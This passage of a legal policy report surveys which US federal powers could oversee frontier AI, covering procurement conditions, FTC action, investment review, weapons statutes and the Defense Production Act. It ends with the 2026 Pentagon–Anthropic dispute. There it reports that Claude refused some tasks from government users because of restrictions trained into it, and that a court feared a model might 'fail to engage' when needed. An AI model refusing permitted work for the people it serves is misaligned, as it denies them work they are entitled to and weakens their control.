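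It was unclear which agencies had to reply. Vought addressed the memorandum to every department and agency, including the independent regulators, but only "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority had to submit a plan. The co-chairs of a White House committee on AI were to decide which agencies those were. A law firm's note in the National Law Review reported that, as far as the firm knew, nobody had yet made that decision. Some of the 41 agencies in the Stanford study may therefore have doubted that they had to reply, and the compliance rate depends on whether they had to. The contrast between the health and energy departments suggests that the template's wording also caused trouble, since one department read it broadly and the other's answer fits only a narrow reading.

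Lawrence, Cui and Ho attribute much of the government's weak record on AI policy to a shortage of resources and senior leadership. A small agency could plausibly have had nobody to spare for a survey of statutes. But a lack of people who understood AI is a poor explanation for the Department of Energy, which had set up an AI office in 2019 and still replied with one sentence. A proper test would compare staff at the agencies that answered with staff at those that did not, and the published replies do not allow that.

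The last explanation is self-interest. An agency that claims a power may gain budget and standing, while one that disclaims it avoids blame for not having used it. Vought's memorandum gave agencies another reason not to list powers over AI, because an agency that listed one would have to explain how it would avoid hampering innovation. The health department's generous reading of its health-records powers is consistent with self-interest, as is OSHA's satisfaction with its general duty clause in 1986, but careful lawyers with no interest in the outcome might have written the same words. Either way, the remedy for someone compiling an inventory is to check each answer against the statute and to ask a second agency or an outside lawyer about the powers that an agency says it lacks.

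The biotechnology group had avoided most of these problems. Its members drew up one index, published the agencies' statements side by side and took comments before the final version, so anyone could see the gaps and overlaps between agencies. Companies with products to sell also wanted to know which agencies regulated them. In 2021 each agency filled in its own form, and few AI developers had reason to press an agency that had not claimed power over them.

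### Asking the public what gets in the way

In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House office that had issued the biotechnology framework, published a request for information on regulatory reform for AI. The office asked the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance and procedures that unnecessarily hinder the development, deployment or adoption of AI, as well as waivers and exemptions that agencies could use but rarely did. The request closely resembled the fourth part of Vought's template, on barriers, but it omitted the other parts and sought answers from companies and citizens instead of agencies.

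That question is worth asking because a company knows which form has delayed its product, and the agency that wrote the form may not. Some rules also assume a human driver or a paper record and add no safety when applied to software. The answers provide a rough inventory as well, since each complaint identifies a legal power that somebody is using on an AI company.

But the complaints will leave out powers that no official has ever used, because those powers delay nobody and companies have no reason to report them. The president's authority under Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, which arguably covers data centres in wartime, is unlikely to come up in a complaint about red tape. A company that knew of such a power might also prefer not to draw attention to it. Lawyers outside government have had to look for such dormant powers themselves.

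| Exercise | Who answered | What they had to identify | What the answers tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, 1984–86 | A White House working group and the agencies | Laws that fit each kind of product | Research, and organisms outside the chosen definitions |
| Executive Order 13859, 2019 | Agencies with regulatory powers | Authorities relevant to AI applications | Depends on the guidance, which narrowed the question |
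| M-21-06 template, 2020 | The same agencies | Statutes for regulations specifically on AI | General laws, powers to give orders, general-purpose models |
| Request for information, 2025 | The public | Federal rules that hinder AI | Powers that nobody has used |

The two AI exercises were biased by their purpose. Both administrations wanted to know where regulation might slow the industry down, and they worded their questions accordingly. An official preparing for an emergency would instead need to ask each agency which orders it could give an AI developer within a week, what finding or declaration it would need first, and who would have to sign.

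## Surveys by outside lawyers of powers over frontier AI

Most agencies never reported which of their powers could apply to AI, so lawyers and policy researchers outside government searched for those powers themselves. In June 2024 Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published a survey of agencies that deal with work, schools, housing and finance. A month later the Institute for Law and AI published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by Charlie Bullock and four colleagues. The June survey was mostly about protecting people from decisions that AI systems help to make, while the memorandum was about controlling the most capable models themselves, and the two lists have little in common.

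### The July 2024 memorandum

Bullock and his colleagues started from an ideal scheme and searched for existing powers that could provide parts of it. Under that scheme, the government would track and license the hardware for frontier models and the creation of those models, and would license their proliferation, or release. Licensing requires a stronger power than tracking. An agency can track training runs if companies have to report them, but to license them it must be able to refuse permission.

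The 2024 survey concludes that existing powers cannot supply the whole scheme. A licensing regime for a transformative technology normally needs an act of Congress, and the authors think a president should almost never create one alone. They listed the possible powers anyway because new legislation might be years away. Unlike the Senate staff of 1973, who excluded remote provisions, they chose to include too much rather than too little. Their list contains powers that they expected nobody to use, that would help only indirectly, or that would face serious challenges in court, so an entry is not an endorsement.

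The memorandum has eleven sections, ordered from most to least relevant. For each power, the authors estimated how likely officials were to use it for oversight, in words instead of percentages to avoid giving a false impression of confidence. They declined to estimate whether any use would survive a lawsuit, since that would depend on the details. The reason is fair, but an official would most want to know the answer. The authors also did not quite keep to this limit, since they predicted that safety conditions in federal contracts would probably survive a lawsuit and that a licensing regime built on the select agent law probably would not.

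A summary table in *Existing Authorities* splits the eleven sections into fifteen entries:

| Power | Could apply to | Likelihood of use for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII (collecting information, voluntary agreements) | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Already in use; reasonably likely to go further |
| Defense Production Act, Title I (priority contracts, allocation) | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Reasonably likely |
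| Defense Production Act, Title III (subsidies and purchases) | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Already in use; further use possible |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |
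| Federal funding conditions | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consumer protection | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Foreign-investment review | Hardware, creation | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Atomic Energy Act | Creation, proliferation | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| Copyright law | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely directly; could help |
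| Antitrust law | Hardware, creation | Unlikely directly; could help |
| Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |
| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |

These ratings are hard to check against later events because they have no time limit and "further use possible" is hard to prove wrong. The placement of section 606(c) is also misleading, since the paper discusses it alongside IEEPA under emergency powers but rates it far lower. Title I is rated "reasonably likely" in the table, but the text describes its use for licensing hardware or training as unlikely, so the rating presumably covers milder uses.

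A better test is whether a president uses a power that the memorandum treats as unlikely or omits. It omits supply-chain risk designations, which exclude a supplier from certain government contracts on security grounds, and the Department of Energy's emergency powers over electricity. Two of its "already in use" ratings, for Title VII and IEEPA, soon lost much of their support because both relied on Executive Order 14110, which lasted only six more months.

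### Conditions on federal money

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for government purchasing by executive order. Courts generally uphold such an order if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to the act's purpose of economical and efficient procurement. Bullock and colleagues call this test lenient and expect that an order putting AI safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts would pass it. The president would probably need legislation to attach conditions to research grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the general welfare. However, agencies often have considerable discretion in running grant programmes.

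Contract conditions would go into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, which already requires special clauses for some products. For example, contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners must include detailed requirements to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. A clause for AI could forbid contractors to publish any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. Other clauses could prescribe safety practices during training or make contractors report every purchase and sale of certain chips, and contractors would then need something very like a licence.

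The government had already used funding this way in biosecurity. Executive Order 14110 directed the White House science office to write a framework encouraging companies that make DNA to screen their customers, so that terrorists could not order the ingredients of a biological weapon. The office released the framework in April 2024, and recipients of federal research funding were to follow it.

An AI developer could avoid the conditions attached to federal money by giving up the money. The authors suggest narrowing this gap by forbidding federal contractors and grant recipients from doing business with companies that ignore the conditions. They describe the idea as novel and aggressive, but think it would probably hold up in court.

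That confidence seems too high. A clause about the software that the government buys plainly concerns procurement, but a clause about what a company releases to the rest of the world, or whom its customers deal with, has a much weaker connection to economical purchasing. A court could see such a clause as regulation of an industry and apply the major questions doctrine, which has become a greater threat to presidential action since 2024. The institute, known as LawAI for short, notes in a commentary that the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

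Despite these doubts, ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, took up the proposal in May 2026. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) urged the administration to make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and approval for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models, would help develop the evaluation methods. ARI wanted a regime that the government could enforce immediately, and contract conditions provide one for companies that value federal business.

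### The Federal Trade Commission and the deletion of models

The FTC can use its power to demand information to learn about frontier models, but to change what a company does, it would have to rely on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material.

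The Commission enforces section 5 case by case, but a series of cases can come to resemble regulation, as its data-security lawsuits did. It argued that companies acted unfairly when they failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. The vast majority of these cases ended in settlements that committed companies to specified security practices and outside audits. Several settlements also required companies to delete models developed with illegally collected data.

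Bullock and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat AI developers the same way. It would claim that releasing a model without following accepted safety practices is unfair, then write those practices into a settlement. The FTC could act before anyone was injured, because the law covers likely harm. It could also pursue a developer if criminals foreseeably misused its model, on the theory that the developer had supplied the means of deception. Bullock and colleagues see this as a stopgap until Congress creates a proper licensing system.

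Deletion would be a drastic remedy for a frontier model, but the precedents are narrow. Companies agreed to it in settlements over how they had obtained their data. A developer that had trained a dangerous model on lawful data could argue that those cases do not apply. Deletion also does little once a company has published the model's weights.

The main legal objection to using section 5 against catastrophic risks is that it is a consumer-protection law. The victim of an attack planned with a model's help may never have been the developer's customer, and a court would have to decide whether the section covers such an injury. Commentators cited in the memorandum call section 5 an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. Judges have also had few chances to decide how far unfairness extends, because so many of the data-security cases settled. The AI cases the Commission had brought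 by 2024 were much smaller. They concerned fake social media accounts, deceptive chatbots and Automators LLC, which the Commission accused of exaggerating what its AI tools could do.

### Review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can recommend that the president block a deal or undo a completed one. Between 2012 and mid-2024, presidents blocked six deals on its recommendation, all involving Chinese investors. Three of the target companies made chips or chipmaking equipment.

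Congress widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in 2018, after a Pentagon report warned that China was acquiring minority stakes in American startups to avoid the committee's review. The committee can now examine stakes too small to give control if the business develops critical technology, and President Biden told it in 2022 to treat AI as such a technology. Foreign investors in a frontier developer therefore face something close to a licensing requirement.

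*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025), by a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, describes the procedure more fully. The committee considers the threat from the investor, the vulnerability that the deal creates and the consequences of the deal. If any one of these is zero, it finds no risk. Investors need not notify the committee of most deals, but many do because clearance protects them from a later review. If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions and assign an agency to monitor them. In one case, the Biden administration made a venture capital firm linked to the oil company Saudi Aramco sell its shares in a Silicon Valley startup that designs AI chips.

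None of this lets the committee tell an American-owned company what to train or release. It needs a foreign investor and a covered transaction, and Massey describes two situations that fall outside its reach. The committee decided that it could not review Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, although a Saudi prince was among the investors, because Musk is a US citizen. It also cannot review a greenfield investment, in which a foreign company builds a new business from nothing and hires local staff. (Massey goes too far when he writes later that no foreign deal in an American AI startup is covered, since the Saudi case shows otherwise.)

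The definition of critical technology is another weakness. It includes "emerging and foundational technologies", which the Commerce Department is supposed to identify. According to Massey, the department had issued 38 specific controls by 2022 but had defined neither term. Under its 2020 charter, the department's advisory committee on emerging technology had an annual operating cost of $37,861 and about a third of one employee's time.

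### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons law

The Atomic Energy Act controls information as well as materials. It protects Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and forbids people to disclose it when they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Bullock and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced model might infer Restricted Data from public sources, even if its developer never intended it to. The Department of Energy already runs a permit system for access to the data. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop any act that the department believes will break the law.

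To build a licensing scheme on this, the department would issue a regulation declaring that models which fail certain safety criteria are likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data. Developers of those models would then need permits. Applying rules about data to models is a stretch, because a model's weights contain a bomb design only in the sense that someone might be able to extract one by prompting the model. The paper raises two further objections. A permit required before publication could be an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, like the encryption rules of the 1990s. The government might also find it hard to show, before release, that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the country.

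Two other statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, make it a crime to develop such weapons or help others do so, and both let the government sue for an injunction to prevent it. The government could argue that releasing a model useful for making these weapons amounts to knowingly assisting in their development. If judges accepted the argument, the government could block such releases through individual lawsuits, without a licensing agency.

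The chemical weapons act is more promising for this purpose than the biological weapons act. It forbids assisting "any person", while the biological act refers to assisting "a foreign state or any organization", which might exclude a lone attacker. An injunction under the chemical act can also cover preparation for forbidden conduct, so the government might seek one while a company was still training a model.

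Both arguments depend on the word "knowingly". A company that offers a general-purpose model to millions of people knows that some of them may misuse it, but that is very different from knowingly helping a weapons project. Most reported cases have been prosecutions of people for possessing dangerous agents or weapons, and no court has used either act to block a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The knowledge requirement could also put careful companies at a disadvantage. The government would find it easier to sue a developer that tested its model and found that it helps with weapons than one that never tested and can deny knowing.

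The lowest entry in the memorandum is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress authorised in 2002 after letters containing anthrax killed five people and made seventeen others ill. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture use the programme to regulate who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. Under 42 U.S.C. § 262a(b), the health department must establish "safeguard and security measures" that keep these agents away from terrorists and other criminals.

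An article in the *Journal of Emerging Technologies* argued that this wording would allow the health department to make DNA-synthesis companies check orders against a database of known pathogens. Bullock and colleagues extend the argument to AI, reasoning that a model that explains how to make a pathogen can give criminals access to it, just as a company that sells DNA can. They think the department could perhaps supervise models designed for drug discovery or gene editing, but lacks the expertise and resources to supervise frontier models in general.

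The statute gives this reading little support. The subsection's heading refers only to transfers of listed agents and toxins, and the department's regulations under it cover nothing else. The paper predicts that courts would find that the department lacks the power to base an AI licensing regime on this subsection. The same reading is much easier to defend for DNA orders, because a synthesis company ships physical material that could become a listed agent.

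### Copyright and antitrust

Copyright holders could halt training without any official deciding to. Authors and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on their work. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and one dataset contained more than 100,000 copyrighted works, so Bullock and colleagues put the upper bound for damages above $15 billion. A court could also forbid training on copyrighted material, and they suggest that Congress might then add a licensing requirement to any relief it gave the industry. This power belongs in an inventory mainly as a warning, because private plaintiffs hold it and would use it for their own reasons.

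Enforcing antitrust law, by contrast, could stop companies from slowing down. An agreement among developers to pause when one of them finds a dangerous capability may be an illegal agreement not to compete. Even sharing test results could create legal risk. The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance saying which agreements they would tolerate, or the president could approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. There is some precedent for considering national security in antitrust cases. When the FTC sued the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Justice Department opposed the FTC on national security grounds, and an appeals court sided with Qualcomm.

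### A survey aimed at other harms

Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress were inspired by the health department's answer to the 2020 template. They wanted similar lists from other agencies and decided to write some themselves. To keep the work to a reasonable length, they covered only the White House and its budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators, and nine financial bodies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each chapter describes an agency's exposure to AI, lists statutes the agency could use and recommends how to use them. There are more than 80 recommendations in total.

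The sample of agencies explains most of the difference from Bullock's list. The survey has no chapter on the FTC or the Commerce Department, which it describes as already making progress, yet they hold several of the powers that Bullock ranked highest. Both surveys cover the Treasury, but one treats it as a financial regulator and the other as the agency that wrote the foreign-investment rules.

The choice of agencies reflected a concern with harms already happening in 2024, when lenders were using AI to decide on loans and landlords were using it to screen tenants. Someone who has lost a home to a faulty screening program needs a remedy against the landlord or the program's seller, and housing regulators already deal with landlords. Bullock and his colleagues, by contrast, were worried about a model that helps someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, where a remedy after the event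 would come too late. The powers relevant to that concern are those over chips, training and release, which belong to other parts of the government.

The June proposals probably carry less legal risk, because a bank regulator that examines a lender's software is doing roughly what Congress set it up to do. The authors did not analyse that risk, but they called such analysis "a necessary precursor to action" and warned that *Chevron* deference was unlikely to survive intact. They also urged agencies that had never answered the 2020 template to answer it, even if late.

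### Later lists

Massey's 2025 article is narrower than either survey. He looked for laws that keep foreign adversaries away from American models and found them mainly in investment review, export controls and IEEPA. His account of current law does not cover funding conditions, the FTC or the weapons statutes.

He adds two powers that Bullock did not discuss, both based on IEEPA. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can forbid dealings in information technology connected with foreign adversaries, a category that covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela. The other power controls American investment abroad. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have required American investors to report certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10²³ computational operations to train. The rules prohibit those investments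 above 10²⁵ operations, or above 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Smaller systems can also fall under the rules if they have military or surveillance uses.

Neither power lets an official stop an American developer from publishing a model at home. Massey regards open publication as the main gap in the system because the laws he describes mostly regulate transactions. If Huawei, the Chinese technology company, downloaded an open model from Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, there would be no sale or investment to block. He concludes that Congress should extend investment review to greenfield projects and create an AI agency, along with a committee to decide how open new models should be.

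By May 2026 the question was more urgent because the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) narrowed the national security powers that might make such a review compulsory to the Defense Production Act, IEEPA and the Communications Act. They rejected all three, the last two in a couple of sentences. They did not examine funding conditions or section 5 of the FTC Act, so their conclusion that the administration lacked authority to order vetting holds only for the powers they considered.

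Instead, they proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before general release. If the tests showed that the model could attack critical systems, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could use the Homeland Security Act to draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund could pay for checking and protecting the networks of local governments and companies. The 2024 memorandum omits this power, probably because it helps possible victims prepare rather than restricting the developer.

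However, the fund can be used only if the director determines that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. But a release makes many attacks more likely without pointing to any particular one, so it is doubtful that it meets the requirement for a specific incident. Their reading may be right, though it stretches the statute in much the same way as the readings they reject. It is less likely to be challenged in court, since a company that receives free help with its network has little reason to sue.

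In November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. Bullock and his colleagues had dealt with this only in passing, for example when they described the reports on protecting model weights that Executive Order 14110 required. Some of the powers on their list could be used to improve security as well as to control release. For example, the government could use a contract clause to make a developer protect its weights from theft or to stop it from publishing them.

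## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act (DPA) fills the first three rows of the 2024 survey's table, yet Ball and Frazier rejected it two years later as a basis for compulsory review of new models. One difficulty is that the DPA contains separate powers with different holders and conditions, so lawyers have to test each one separately. President Biden's administration used the DPA to collect the results of AI developers' safety tests, while President Trump's administration threatened to use it for a nearly opposite purpose, to obtain a model without its developer's restrictions.

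Three of the DPA's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I covers priorities and allocation, and Title III covers subsidies for production. Title VII contains general provisions, including powers to demand information and form agreements with industry, and the legal basis for reviewing foreign investments.

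### Priority orders and allocation

Under Title I, the president can require a capable company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of its other work. The Pentagon and other agencies hold many of the same powers by delegation. An official uses them by putting a priority rating on a purchase order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) put the Pentagon's uses of Title I at more than 300,000 a year.

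Allocation is much rarer. The president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, if he thinks national defence requires it. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. The 2024 survey says no administration has used the power since the end of the Cold War, but *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) counts the redirection of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic among the uses of Title I's broader powers. It is safer for an inventory to describe the power as barely used since the Korean War, which is roughly how Rozenshtein summarises Baker's research.

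Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before using allocation to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way. Presidents Trump and Biden both made these findings for pandemic supplies. They are easier to make for compute than for models. Advanced chips are often scarce, and Baker suggests that the government might claim priority for chip production or, in a crisis, for access to cloud computing. But anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so a president who wanted to use allocation to keep a model off the market would struggle to call it scarce.

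Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divided the Title I powers by type of resource. It gave powers over food to the Department of Agriculture, energy to the Department of Energy, and most other goods and services to the Commerce Department, which would normally handle an order about chips or models. In September 2026 Trump changed these assignments by letting the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. He had already revised the 2012 order once that year. An inventory compiled in August would now be out of date on which departments can use those energy powers independently.

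### Subsidies, compulsory information and voluntary agreements

Title III lets the government expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon administers most of the money. Baker writes that the president must first make seven determinations, which he cannot delegate. One is that industry cannot or will not provide the capacity in a reasonable time without help. A president can weaken this limit by waiving some of the statute's requirements. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Trump did so to support petroleum production and refining. Title III could pay for chip factories or better security at a developer's data centre, but the government cannot use it to prohibit any activity.

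Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas. The Commerce Department uses it to survey industries. Companies can ask for confidential treatment, but the president may override it in the interest of national defence. When George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he warned that in peacetime the section "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses. The surveys usually concern supply problems. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, which Newsroom America lists under the DPA. When Baker wrote in 2021, the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994.

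Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements that give cooperating companies a defence against antitrust suits. In June 2026 Trump delegated this power to the Defense Secretary so that weapons manufacturers could work together on shortages during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that this step took nine months. AI developers could use such an agreement to share test results or pause a kind of training together. But each developer would have to consent, and nine months is a long time in AI development.

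| Part of the DPA | What it allows | Who exercises it | Example | Expires with the DPA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Put a contract ahead of a company's other work | Commerce, the Pentagon and other agencies | Routine defence purchases | Yes |
| Title I, allocation | Distribute materials, services and facilities on set conditions | The same agencies; the president makes the findings for civilian markets | Metals in the Korean War | Yes |
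| Title III | Lend, buy and subsidise | The president decides; the Pentagon administers most of it | Petroleum production and refining | Yes |
| Section 705 | Demand reports and records | Commerce | Reports on AI training under Biden | Yes, but its text adds two years |
| Section 708 | Shield agreed cooperation from antitrust suits | Officials the president authorises | Munitions, June 2026 | No |

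### The reporting duty of Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first use of the DPA on frontier AI. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own technical threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological data. Besides reporting on its training, security and adversarial tests, a company had to say who held the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size. (The same order's plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.)

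In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would tell the bureau whether it had crossed the threshold or expected to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Critics doubted that section 705 allowed the government to require reports on AI safety tests. The section covers information that the president needs to administer the DPA, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau argued that the military would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure. Critics replied that a permanent duty to report safety tests on commercial products was regulation that Congress had not authorised, and Republicans called the requirement overreach.

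The government had a good case for asking some of the questions. Whether a foreign state could steal a model's weights is plainly relevant to defence. The link to defence is weaker for a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to the public. A duty with no end date also looks less like a study each time it recurs. No court decided the matter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the bureau had finished its rule.

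The revocation did not change section 705. Another president could restore the reporting duty with a new order and start from the bureau's draft, but would face the same objections. An inventory therefore needs one entry for the statute and another for each order or regulation issued under it. Otherwise, a reader who learns that the duty has ended may conclude that the government no longer has the power to ask for the information.

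### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract included Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

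Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis on the website Lawfare the next day. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power Biden had used. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA did not apply to AI at all. But whether Title I could compel Anthropic to comply depended on what the Pentagon demanded.

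The Pentagon could have demanded that Anthropic process its requests for the existing service before those of other customers. This is the ordinary use of Title I, which officials already apply to software and IT services, and Anthropic would have had little ground for refusing. But faster access would have gained the Pentagon nothing in this dispute, which was about what Claude could be used for.

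Rozenshtein thought the government was most likely to demand the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could say that it wanted the product Anthropic already sold, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it didn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), normally lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A company can also reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its established terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override both protections, so Anthropic could not have relied on them for long. The government could also have avoided the priority rules by using the Act's allocation clause, which lets the president set "conditions". Charlie Bullock,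 who led the 2024 survey, thought neither side had a "slam dunk" argument. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government.

The most extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to train the restrictions out of Claude. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly say that the president can make a company create one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that he can. Baker argues that Congress should have said so plainly if it wanted that result. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, but the major questions doctrine would count against it.

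The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused, saying the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger position under the DPA. Anthropic could also have raised a free-speech objection that Apple's case did not settle. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, an order to retrain it might compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

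Changing the contract and retraining the model may be harder to separate than this analysis suggests. Evidence in the later litigation showed that Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, and that Claude had refused tasks from government users as a result. Deleting a contract clause would not have made the model perform those tasks, so the Pentagon might have had to make the harder demand that Anthropic retrain it.

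The same reasoning would apply if a government wanted more safeguards. A president could try to use the allocation clause to set safety conditions on how a developer sells access to its model, and could cite Hegseth's broad reading. Baker's objection to an order to remove safeguards would also apply to an order to train new ones into the model.

Since disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can do within days. The result was hard to predict because Baker found few lawsuits over the DPA outside foreign investment, and most of the leading cases dated from the 1950s. This uncertainty gave both sides a reason to settle, but the company had the stronger reason because it risked criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. Baker had observed that a power the government might have is sometimes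 "sufficient leverage" to get a result without being used. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The supply-chain risk designation

Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon chose to exclude the company rather than compel it. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Rozenshtein had already noticed that Hegseth's two threats fit together awkwardly. A DPA order would have rested on the premise that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation rested on the premise that it was a danger.

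One of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems and tell contractors not to use it as a subcontractor. He must first determine in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

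The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power to agency heads across the government under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, but its definition is broader. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and it covers those who may "otherwise manipulate" a product as well as those who may sabotage it. Challenges to a FASCSA exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

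In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March blocking the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her injunction is now permanent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports.

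The D.C. Circuit left the FASCSA designation in force while it considered the other case, and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and that Claude had refused some tasks. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The government did not have to show malice, and Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

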